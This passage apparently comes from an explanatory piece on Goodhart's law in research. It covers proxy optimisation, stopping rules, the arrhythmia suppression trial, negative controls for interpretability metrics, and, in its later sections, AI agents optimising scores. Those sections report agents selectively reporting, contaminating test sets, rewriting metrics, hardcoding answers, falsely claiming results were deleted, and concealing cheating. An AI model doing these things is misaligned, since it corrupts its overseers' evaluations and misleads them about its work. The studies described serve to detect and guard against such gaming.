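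Better proxies delay the fall but do not prevent it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Another remedy is to collect new judgements partway through and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

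### Looking for the peak

A researcher can test for extremal Goodhart by plotting an independent measurement of the goal against the optimisation pressure. Suppose she draws 5 variants at random from a pool of 1,000 scored ones, keeps the one with the highest score, and assesses its true value independently of the score, for example by asking an expert. She repeats this several times and averages the results, then does the same with draws of 20, 100 and 500. The reader of papers could read five papers in some weeks, ten in others and twenty in others, and have a colleague question her about what she read.

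If the curve keeps rising, but more slowly than the score, she is seeing ordinary regressional error. If it turns down, she has searched too hard and should have stopped at the peak. Heavy-tailed luck can also turn the curve down, but she can tell the two apart with the retest on new data described earlier, because only lucky scores will drop.

She needs many readings to see the start of a decline. In the circle example, the average true value falls from 1.45 to 1.28 between scores of 2.1 and 2.5, but individual options at each level vary by more than that. Even with perfect readings, she would need about fifty winners at each level to be fairly sure of the difference.

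### Watching the correlation and the gap

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried to detect the failure while it was happening. They trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words. The proxy took no account of whether the answer was right. In parallel they recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which played no part in the training. They compared the two with these measures:

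- The rolling correlation is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a window of recent answers. It should be close to 1 if the proxy is healthy and drift towards 0 or below if it isn't.
- The Regret Gap is the rise in the proxy minus α times the rise in the true reward. Here α is the number of proxy points that went with one point of true reward during the first tenth of training. If α is 2, and the proxy later rises by 3 while the true reward rises by 1, the gap is 1.

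By the end of training, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the gap was 1.097. Accuracy on 320 test questions had dropped from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model had stopped giving answers in the required form. Its responses had grown to the length limit, which probably cut off many of the final lines where the answer belonged.

Both measures gave the expected result, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation stayed around zero during training, so it didn't show that a good proxy became worse. The citation count may never have had much to do with accuracy. The gap relies on the assumption that proxy and goal moved together during the first tenth of training, but accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell in that period from 50% at the first checkpoint to 33% at the third.

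The true reward was also a poor guide. Before training, the model answered 50% of the test questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% wrongly, for an average of about 0.035. The model lost nearly all its right answers, but the average fell by only about 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, because giving no answer scores about the same as guessing.

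Monitors like these depend on a second measure, which must not share the proxy's weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a warning score based on how lawyerly an answer looks, but it depended mostly on length. Optimizing the proxy was already making answers longer, so almost every answer scored near the maximum and the score no longer separated good answers from bad. A rolling correlation can also give a false alarm when recent scores lie close together, because of the range restriction described earlier. The study used one model and one training run, so its figures show what can happen but don't establish what usually happens.

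### Stopping early

If the goal rises and then falls, a researcher can avoid the fall by stopping in time. Karwowski and colleagues used a geometric explanation of the fall to work out a rule for when to stop without measuring the goal.

Suppose a walker wants to go north, but her compass points north-east, and she always moves in whatever direction takes her furthest north-east. On open ground this works, since every step also takes her north. Then she reaches a wall that runs east-south-east. Following it still takes her further north-east, but it also takes her slightly south. In the simulated worlds, the walls correspond to the limits on what any strategy can achieve.

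The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its gain on open ground, where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the goal. The walker's compass is off by 45°, so her threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. Along the wall she gains only 0.38 per step, so she stops there and loses nothing. If she had believed her compass was off by at most 20°, her threshold would have been 0.34, and she would have kept walking.

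With a correct bound, the rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But it stops as soon as any goal within the angle could get worse, and usually the actual goal would have kept improving. Stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the simulated world, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. If the bound is wrong, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A researcher can estimate the bound by comparing proxy and goal on a sample of options, though this again requires measuring the goal independently.

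Language models are often trained with a penalty for moving far from their starting point, but this may be no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Choosing at random among the good options

Quantilization is another way to limit the pressure. The researcher picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a set of options she has reason to trust, instead of taking the option with the highest score. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the average error across the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate of her choice is at most c/f.

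Suppose a researcher has 100 options with an average error of 0.05, so the errors add up to 5. In the worst case, the option with the highest score has the entire error of 5. If she picks at random from the top ten instead, the worst case is that those ten contain all the error, and her expected overestimate is 0.5. She can also start from the largest expected overestimate she is willing to accept, r, and pick at random from the top fraction f = c/r of the options, where c is the average error.

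The drawback is that she usually passes over the highest-scoring option, which is often better than the one she picks. In the circle example, a random choice from the top tenth has an average true value of about 1.2, and one from the top hundredth about 1.4, compared with 1.45 at the peak. These averages stay the same however many options she generates, but the highest-scoring option gets worse once she has more than a few hundred.

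Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can easily find a trustworthy set of options or estimate c. A researcher might use the methods she would have considered before she began optimising, and check a random sample of them against the goal. But she could easily miss rare errors. If one option in a thousand has an error of 100 and the rest have none, the average error is 0.1, yet a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 95% of the time. She would then have little reason not to lower f. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering f will seem to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

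## Raising the measure without touching the goal

Causal Goodhart can begin with the first small improvement in a measure, well within the range where the measure has always worked. The reader who began to favour short papers could have run into it at six papers a week. Her paper count had tracked her understanding in weeks when she read whatever she needed, but that was no evidence that it would still do so once she chose papers to raise the count.

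### Finding a high score and producing one

In the earlier example of the 100 variants, where goal and error vary equally, a variant that the researcher finds with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If she takes an average variant and pushes its score up to 3 by a route that doesn't affect the goal, its expected true value is still 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning keeps the two apart:

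E[G | M = 3] = 1.5

E[G | do(M = 3)] = 0

The word "do" means that someone set M to 3 rather than observing that it was 3. Even a strong correlation is evidence only about the first line, because the second depends on what causes what. If the measure causes the goal, raising the measure will raise the goal too. For example, a researcher who counts her hours of sleep because she wants to be alert will usually be more alert after sleeping longer.

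Picking the best of a hundred finished programs by test score can't produce causal Goodhart, because it changes none of the programs. But researchers usually go on to edit a program after seeing its score and then test it again, and each edit is an intervention that may raise the score without improving the program.

### Shared causes, intermediaries and direct manipulation

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by which variable a person changes. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes".

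When the goal and the measure share a cause X, the diagram is goal ← X → measure, and the researcher changes X. Suppose she wants a program that sorts long reports accurately, but tests variants on short letters because they are quicker to check. Accuracy on both depends on X, the size of the language model inside the program. If X and the separate influences on each accuracy all vary equally, the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.5. She then gives every variant the largest model available, and accuracy rises on both letters and reports. But X no longer varies, so the correlation among the improved variants is zero, and choosing the variant that does best on letters gains her nothing more on reports. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which makes their scores on two different tests less closely related.

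With an intermediary, the diagram is goal → X → measure, and again she changes X. Understanding a paper (the goal) makes her summary of it clearer (X), and a clearer summary gets a higher rating from a colleague (the measure). If she has a chatbot rewrite every summary in clear prose, the ratings go up and no longer depend on what she understood. Her understanding may be no worse, but she can no longer use the ratings to check it.

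In metric manipulation, someone changes the measure itself, regardless of how the goal used to affect it. A teacher who alters grades does this, but an honest researcher can do it too. Suppose her program sorts 70 of 100 documents correctly and crashes on 10. She decides the crashes are a separate problem and leaves those documents out of the test. Her score rises from 70% to 78% (70 out of 90), although the program sorts every document exactly as before.

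All of these can happen even if she was right about how the measure originally worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a sound model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but forgets that many windmills will slow the wind.

A person can also be wrong about causes without producing causal Goodhart. Suppose the researcher doesn't realise that model size drives both accuracies, and her next batch of variants happens to use models that are all the same size. Her test on letters is then useless for choosing among them, even though she has changed nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant liken this to extremal Goodhart.

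### A trial that counted deaths

When Garrabrant proposed the causal category in 2017, he wrote that most of the examples he could think of sounded obnoxious, such as eating caviar to become rich. He thought people usually avoid such naive errors, but experts in medicine have made at least one.

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. When hospitals began continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, doctors came to see the extra beats as possible forerunners of a fatal rhythm and gave drugs to suppress them. They did this for two decades without empirical evidence that it helped, according to the review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

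The doctors were relying on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner or is easier to record than the outcome patients care about and is used in its place. A portable monitor can soon show whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but finding out whether the drug prevents deaths takes a large trial and many months.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to do this. Its investigators recruited 2,309 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. They first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on them. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients, whose surrogate a drug could improve, entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

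*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). There was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. According to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the trial's safety board saw these figures "to its surprise" on 11 April 1989. The investigators then stopped giving the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

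A second trial continued with moricizine and also ended early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo in the trial's longer phase. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the results gave no sign of a benefit.

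Drug companies had records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, and *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that these records showed no sign of the danger. One likely reason is that some heart attack survivors die whatever treatment they receive. Without a placebo group, nobody could tell that a death rate of 7.7% would have been 3.0% without the drugs.

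A later analysis of both trials shows how the surrogate could have misled a careful doctor. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress, and still about a third fewer after adjustment for differences such as age and earlier heart failure. A doctor who compared patients whose extra beats disappeared on a drug with those whose extra beats persisted would have seen the first group live longer, and could easily have credited the drug. Successful suppression identified patients at lower risk (selection), but continuing to suppress their extra beats with encainide or flecainide raised that risk (intervention).

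A damaged heart probably causes both the extra beats and the deaths, so the drugs changed the measure without repairing the damage. That would explain why they failed to help, but not why they killed people. They must also have harmed the heart in some other way, and the investigators did not know how. The trial therefore can't rule out that extra beats contribute to deaths, because a larger harm may have hidden a small benefit from suppressing them. It does show that the surrogate failed to predict these drugs' effect on survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal conditions for a valid surrogate. The central one is that, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a patient had should not improve the prediction of the true outcome. A drug with a second, hidden effect on survival breaks this condition.

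The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### A cause the researcher hasn't noticed

John Wentworth's *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022) describes his time as a data scientist at a startup that wanted more website visitors to sign up. His team ran A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page and compare how many visitors click through to the next step. When a change made a difference, the team took it as evidence of what visitors wanted to read or which button they preferred.

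Wentworth was looking into an odd pattern in the daily sign-ups when he found from the server logs that the site slowed down badly several times a day, and that many visitors left when it did. He made up the figures in his account because he no longer remembers the real ones, but he says the delays had far larger effects than anything else the team had seen. The delays had also caused some of the biggest effects in earlier tests. For example, swapping two screens put an extra screen before the slow one, which hid some of the wait.

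The tests could still correctly show that a swap raised the click-through rate. A company that only wanted more clicks would lose little by misunderstanding why the swap worked. But the team also wanted to learn what visitors cared about, and the results were misleading about that.

This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an ignored additional cause, in which the measure depends on the goal plus some other variable X. Suppose the click-through rate varies with a standard deviation of 1 point because of content and 3 points because of speed. Then λ is 1/(1 + 9), so only a tenth of the winning page's lead comes from its content. Testing the winner again on new visitors wouldn't reveal this, because the page would hide the delay from them too. As long as the team only picks among existing pages, this is a severe case of regressional Goodhart. It becomes causal Goodhart when the team starts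 to change X, for instance by adding screens because they seem to work.

Wentworth blames what he calls one-bit experiments, which are designed to answer a single yes-or-no question. A rise in clicks fits dozens of explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish among them. He recommends recording many different things at once, preferably with instruments that can reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as a microscope or full server logs.

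Richard Feynman told a story about an experimenter who tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in. The rats went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. The experimenter painted the doors to look identical, changed the smell after each run and covered the corridor to hide the lights of the laboratory, but the rats could still tell the doors apart by the sound of the floor. He could stop them only by setting the corridor in sand. A simple count of right and wrong doors would have shown him that the rats weren't learning the task, but not why.

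Extra measurements can produce false alarms, as one reader of Wentworth's post objected, because some of them will be related by chance. A researcher who checks twenty independent and irrelevant variables at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. When she finds something unexpected in her logs, she should test it with a new experiment. Wentworth's team, for example, could have deliberately slowed down one version of a page.

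Wentworth also argues that a researcher learns almost nothing from an experiment that measures only what she intended, because she can usually predict the result. The arrhythmia trial is a counterexample. Its investigators answered a yes-or-no question by counting deaths, and the answer surprised the trial's own safety board. But they couldn't explain the deaths, and richer measurements might have helped.

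### Running the measure where the goal is absent

A negative control is a case where the researcher knows that the goal is absent or unchanged. If the measure goes up anyway, something other than the goal can raise it. The reader of papers could ask a colleague to quiz her on papers she hasn't read. If she scores 60% on those and 75% on equally difficult papers she has read, reading accounts for only about 15 points of her score. Wentworth's team could have changed how fast a page loaded without changing its content.

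One well-studied example comes from research on the inner workings of language models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hope that each component, or latent, will match a recognisable concept. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use another language model to describe them. This model reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation of the latent. It then receives new passages with some words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the latent is active. The latent's automated interpretability score measures how accurate these judgements are, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

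The goal is usually to find concepts that the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the procedure on models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, which range here from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compared each trained model with these versions of it:

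- one with every parameter replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each part of the model
- one that kept the trained representations of individual words and had random parameters everywhere else
- the model as it was before training began.

They trained an autoencoder on each, using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from every autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low.

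Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's representation with fresh random numbers so that a word never looked the same twice. Scores fell almost to 0.5. If this had been the only control, the measure would have passed, because noise removes the patterns of ordinary language as well as anything the model has learned. A good negative control removes the goal and leaves as much else as possible in place. A random network does this better because it still receives real text. Its latents tend to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, but finding it doesn't require a trained model.

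Another measure did separate the trained and random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share p of its activity that fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, where researchers expect to find more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way. But entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, because it was also high when the trained model ran on noise.

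The experiment shows that a high interpretability score is not enough evidence that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. It doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find them, and Heap and colleagues say they make no such claim. They tested only one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing explanations. Nobody was tuning the autoencoders to raise the score, so the result isn't itself a Goodhart effect. But a researcher who did tune for the score might end up with more latents for single words and no more insight into what the model has learned.

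### Replies and later controls

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model, using a different method of scoring explanations. The trained model again scored only slightly higher than the random one on automated interpretability. It did much better on most of the tests that use known labels, such as predicting a labelled property of a text from a few latents, but the random model did better on one test. *SAEBench* cautions against comparing scores across models, partly because even simple classifiers do worse on a random network. This caution also applies to the tests on which the trained model did better.

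*SAEBench* suggests that the problem is more with the interpretability score than with autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) weakens this defence of autoencoders with a different negative control, in which the language model is trained but part of the autoencoder stays frozen at random values. These partly random autoencoders fell only 3–8% short of fully trained ones at predicting labels from the five most useful latents. A method can therefore do well on labelled tests even if much of what it was supposed to learn is random.

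In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents from a random version of GPT-2 also got high scores for their explanations, but they did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. The paper proposes recurrence across training runs as an additional check.

Other measures have been better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder, and compares three trained models with random versions of them. A score of 0.5 is again chance level, and a concept counts as found at 0.75 or above.

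| Model | Score, random version | Score, trained version | Concepts found in random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.84 | 11 of 175 |

The random versions beat guessing because related words have similar representations at the input, and some of this similarity remains after passing through a random network. The control gives a more realistic baseline than 0.5. Mistral's score is 0.34 above guessing, but only 0.16 above what its architecture and the text can produce without training. The comparison used one random version of each model, so it doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

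A failed control can also narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained autoencoder to detect a consistent change in language models after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. As a control, the paper replaced the autoencoder with the same number of random directions, with about as many active at once. The change still stood out from ordinary variation between training runs by about 17 standard deviations, compared with about 16 for the trained autoencoder on a different statistic. Neither method detected a change after reinforcement learning, so the random directions didn't produce a positive result every time. The paper concluded that the change was real but was no evidence about the features the autoencoder had learned. The control also provided a detector that doesn't need a trained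 autoencoder.

### Measures that mislead within subgroups

A measure can track the goal on average but not for some of the people it covers. Suppose a video site changes its recommendations and uses watch time as a proxy for retention, meaning whether people will still be using the site in a year. New users, who make up 80% of the total, watch 10 minutes more a day and become 5 percentage points more likely to stay. Heavy users, the other 20%, watch 5 minutes more but grow tired of the site and become 10 points less likely to stay. Average watch time rises by 9 minutes and retention by 2 points, so the proxy seems to work. If half the users were heavy users, the same change would still raise watch time by 7.5 minutes, but retention would fall by 2.5 points.

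Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes auditing a proxy by its record in past experiments. The audit combines the following quantities:

- the correlation, across experiments, between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the long-term outcome
- the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign
- the fragility rate, which is the share of subgroups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users.

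Amudala tried it on 80 simulated experiments, 50 made from about 14 million advertising records and 30 from the records of 7,176 users of a video app. The best proxies had a fragility rate of 13% in advertising and 68% in video. Yet a rule of launching a change whenever the proxy rose gave the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones.

That accuracy is weak evidence that the proxies are good, because launching was the right decision in every advertising experiment and in all but one of the video experiments. A company that launched everything without looking at any data would have done just as well.

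The fragility rate is also hard to interpret, because it compares the proxy in a subgroup with the outcome for everyone. If watch time falls among heavy users and they leave, the subgroup counts against the proxy, even though the proxy matched their outcome. In the example above, where watch time rises among heavy users and they leave anyway, the fragility rate would not reveal the problem, because retention rises overall. Amudala also acknowledges that the experiments are simulated and that, with many subgroups, some reversals will occur by chance.

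A better check is to compare the effect on the proxy with the effect on the goal within the same subgroup. The researcher should choose the subgroups before she sees the results, and require stronger evidence when there are many. With 12 subgroups, for instance, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, lowering it to about 0.004. She also needs enough cases in each subgroup to measure the goal there, which may rule out all but two or three.

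Evidence from real experiments is more encouraging about proxies in general. Amudala cites an evaluation of 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the results at 63 days 95% of the time, but their precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the launches based on them would have been mistakes. The evaluation tested whether changes that moved the short-term measures also moved the later outcome, which a correlation across users can't establish.

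A lone researcher can do the same on a small scale by listing the last ten changes that raised her score and measuring the goal before and after each one. If the goal rose with the score across her original variants but not across her own changes, those changes probably raised the score through something other than progress on the goal.

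## When other people or AI agents optimise the measure

Researchers often delegate work to a student who tunes the model, a firm that supplies people to label the data, or an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code unattended) that tries to improve a score overnight. The researcher still chooses the measure and acts on it, but no longer sees every step that raised it. Delegating also makes adversarial Goodhart possible, because that effect requires a second party.

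### Known measures and new incentives

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial type in two. In adversarial misalignment, the other party has aims of its own and knows which measure the researcher will select by. It then arranges matters so that her selection serves those aims, although she has offered no reward for a high score. Their simplest model is

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

where R stands for the researcher, A for the other party, and X for the error in her measure.

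Suppose a firm sends a researcher people to label documents, and she keeps those who score highest on a short test. Each person's score is G_R + X, where G_R is their skill and X is how well the test happens to suit them. G_A is the firm's profit on them. Each of these three variables is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the firm sent everyone, half of those with the top score of 2 would be profitable. Instead it sends only people for whom G_A × X is +1, which means profitable workers whom the test suits and unprofitable ones whom it doesn't. The group looks ordinary, since half are skilled, half suit the test and half are profitable. But everyone who scores 2 is now profitable, so she keeps only workers the firm wanted her to keep. They are still skilled, but she would lose out if the profitable workers were the ones who rush through long documents, which a short test wouldn't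 reveal.

In a cobra effect, the researcher herself gives the other party a reason to raise the measure. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The history is doubtful, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it only "supposed". In their notation, the incentive adds her measure to what the other party already wanted:

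G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R

Suppose a researcher pays annotators a bonus when their labels agree, because agreement has so far correlated with careful reading. The annotators start comparing answers before they submit them. This could always have raised agreement, but nobody had done it, so she had no reason to think of it. This is causal Goodhart, carried out by the annotators rather than the researcher. In the non-causal version, the annotators only select which documents to label, choosing the easy ones on which almost anyone would agree and leaving the rest.

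Withdrawing the bonus would probably stop the annotators from optimising the measure, but it wouldn't affect the firm, which never had a bonus. To stop the firm, she would have to choose the candidates herself or keep it from learning what is on the test.

### Objections to the category

Some readers find the adversarial category too broad, because the firm and the annotators have little in common except that neither is the researcher. They also point out that the other three types describe how a measure diverges from a goal, while this one describes who was involved, so a single failure can belong to two types.

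Both objections are right about the logic. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that other agents produce effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". Adversarial Goodhart is therefore not a fourth mechanism, and a researcher who has identified it still has to find out which mechanism produced the effect.

It still matters who was optimising, because people and agents can respond to a correction. If a test happens to favour long answers, a researcher can remove the bias by adjusting for length, but a student who is trying to pass the test may then look for another weakness. When others do the optimising, she also no longer knows how many variants they tried and dropped.

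People and AI agents can inflate a score by changing the work or by changing how it is measured, and the two need different checks. A program that has memorised the answers contains them, so reading it can expose the problem. If a student scored a program without memorised answers on only the easiest cases, reading it won't reveal the problem, and the program has to be measured again.

### Gaming in scientific machine learning

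Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave an AI agent a published paper with its code and data, and told it to improve the paper's main score. They found severe evaluation gaming in 5 of the 12 pilot tasks, which came from five scientific benchmarks. They sorted the gaming into the four categories below, and the right-hand column gives the closest match among the mechanisms described earlier.

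| Category | What the agent did | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Scored only a favourable part of the test set | Regressional |
| Test-set contamination | Used the test data to choose models or settings | Regressional |
| Metric manipulation | Changed the evaluation or invented its own | Causal |
| Direct hardcoding | Wrote in final outputs or copied old predictions | Causal |

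With only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 72%. The rate also depends on the materials. Many of the original code releases lacked a clear metric definition, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script. A hurried student could have made some of the same mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt the tasks. The agent could see only training and validation data, a separate agent scored its work on a hidden test set, and a third agent, the auditor, checked the record of the run for signs of gaming. They tried four agents on 25 tasks, and the auditor flagged no run. Three other agents re-audited half of the runs and agreed. Auditors from three model families had also caught every known case of gaming from the pilot, although this doesn't show that they would catch a kind nobody had noticed. People had both repaired the tasks and hidden the test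 data, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

The best agent improved on the published results by 10.4% on average. Nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as tuning learning rates and enlarging models, and very few came from ideas about the science. The models were more accurate, but the scores would have misled a researcher who used them as a proxy for scientific insight, even without any cheating.

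### Two agents with the same instructions

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on a problem from their own product. The program had to identify the Quran verses in a noisy transcript of a recitation, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitation. Its score was the sum of its error rates on these three tasks, and a program that did nothing scored 2.

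Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, starting from an empty program. For up to an hour or 30 experiments, they changed the code, measured the score on 258 recordings and kept the change if the score improved. This first study had no hidden test set, and the report included the correct verse numbers whenever the program made a mistake.

All six attempts arrived at much the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for single recordings. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments, and its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, many of which were answers to particular recordings.

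For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They kept back 107 recordings as a hidden test, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told both agents that a hidden test existed, and isolated each attempt from the others. Codex's final programs then contained no verse numbers.

| Average of three attempts (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
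| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, hidden recordings, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

They had predicted that Codex's score would worsen much more than Claude Code's on hidden recordings, and it did, by 0.23 compared with 0.05. But almost all of this difference comes from one mistake, accepting a recording that wasn't recitation. The hidden set included only two such recordings, so the penalty was 0.5. A program that rejected such recordings nine times in ten would still accept at least one of the two about a fifth of the time. Without that mistake, Codex's score would have worsened by about 0.06, hardly more than Claude Code's.

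On the other two parts of the task, Codex did better on hidden recordings, which Askarbekuly and colleagues had not expected. Its extra tuning in the second study seems to have been useless but harmless. A researcher who finds that an agent has gamed part of a score should therefore remove that part and test what remains before discarding the work. The best program from the second study scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, against 0.760 for the program that people built over several months. The 0.079 probably makes the program look slightly better than it is, because the team used the hidden recordings to choose it.

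These results come from three attempts by each agent at one task, so they don't establish that one company's agents are more honest than another's. Askarbekuly and colleagues make no such claim.

### Whether an obedient agent is an adversary

Codex broke no rule when it wrote answers into its program, because its instructions told it to lower the score and didn't forbid memorising. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the two agents inferred different aims from the same text. Zhong and colleagues likewise write that gaming "need not require malicious intent".

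This is a cobra effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The researchers gave the agent their measure as its goal, so their instructions created the difference between its goal and theirs. The agent is an "adversary" in the sense that it is a second party optimising something other than what the researchers want, but the word misleadingly suggests hostile intent. The same is true of a student told to reach 90% accuracy.

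Motive affects which remedies work. An agent that has merely taken its instructions literally has no reason to hide its special cases, and a clearer statement of the aim may be enough. Other agents do hide things. In Zhong and colleagues' pilot, gaming included false claims that valid results had been deleted by accident, which obscured failures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. A researcher usually can't tell in advance which kind of agent she has, so her checks shouldn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

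### When the agent can't touch the evaluation

A team at Amazon let AI agents run more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommendation system. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) name "metric fixation" as one of five recurring problems. The agents could see their scores but not change the code that calculated them.

One system sorted millions of books into groups, then into smaller groups within those. The agent had to raise a measure called weighted coherence:

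0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

Each L is the average similarity of the books within a group, from the broadest level (L1) to the narrowest (L3). The agent found that it could raise coherence by allowing more groups, because the books in a small group tend to be more alike. At the deeper levels, groups shrank to a single book, which doesn't help anyone browsing. For example, if L1, L2 and L3 were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, coherence would be 0.47. Splitting the narrowest level into single books would raise it to 0.55, because each book is perfectly similar to itself.

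The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. Chandran and colleagues describe three practices that made the problem less severe:

- reporting several measures to the agent instead of only the main one
- explaining in its instructions why each measure mattered to the people who would use the result
- having a person check the results between runs.

The evidence for these practices is the team's own judgement, since they ran no comparison with and without them. The practices also did not solve the problem. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre consistency and group size together. Chandran and colleagues infer that the targets conflict, in which case honest work could not have met them all. They criticise the agent for never questioning the measure. A person had to do that, and then designed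 a further step outside the model to deal with the conflict.

The agent working on the other system did more than optimise the score. While working on something else, it noticed that the system left out about 83% of the books in the catalogue, and it extended the system to cover them, although nobody had asked for this and the score didn't reward it. Chandran and colleagues think this was possible only because the project description included statistics that exposed the gap, which gives some support for telling an agent what the work is for.

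### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

Finding the cheating doesn't settle what the score should be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In June 2026 it published three estimates:

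| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
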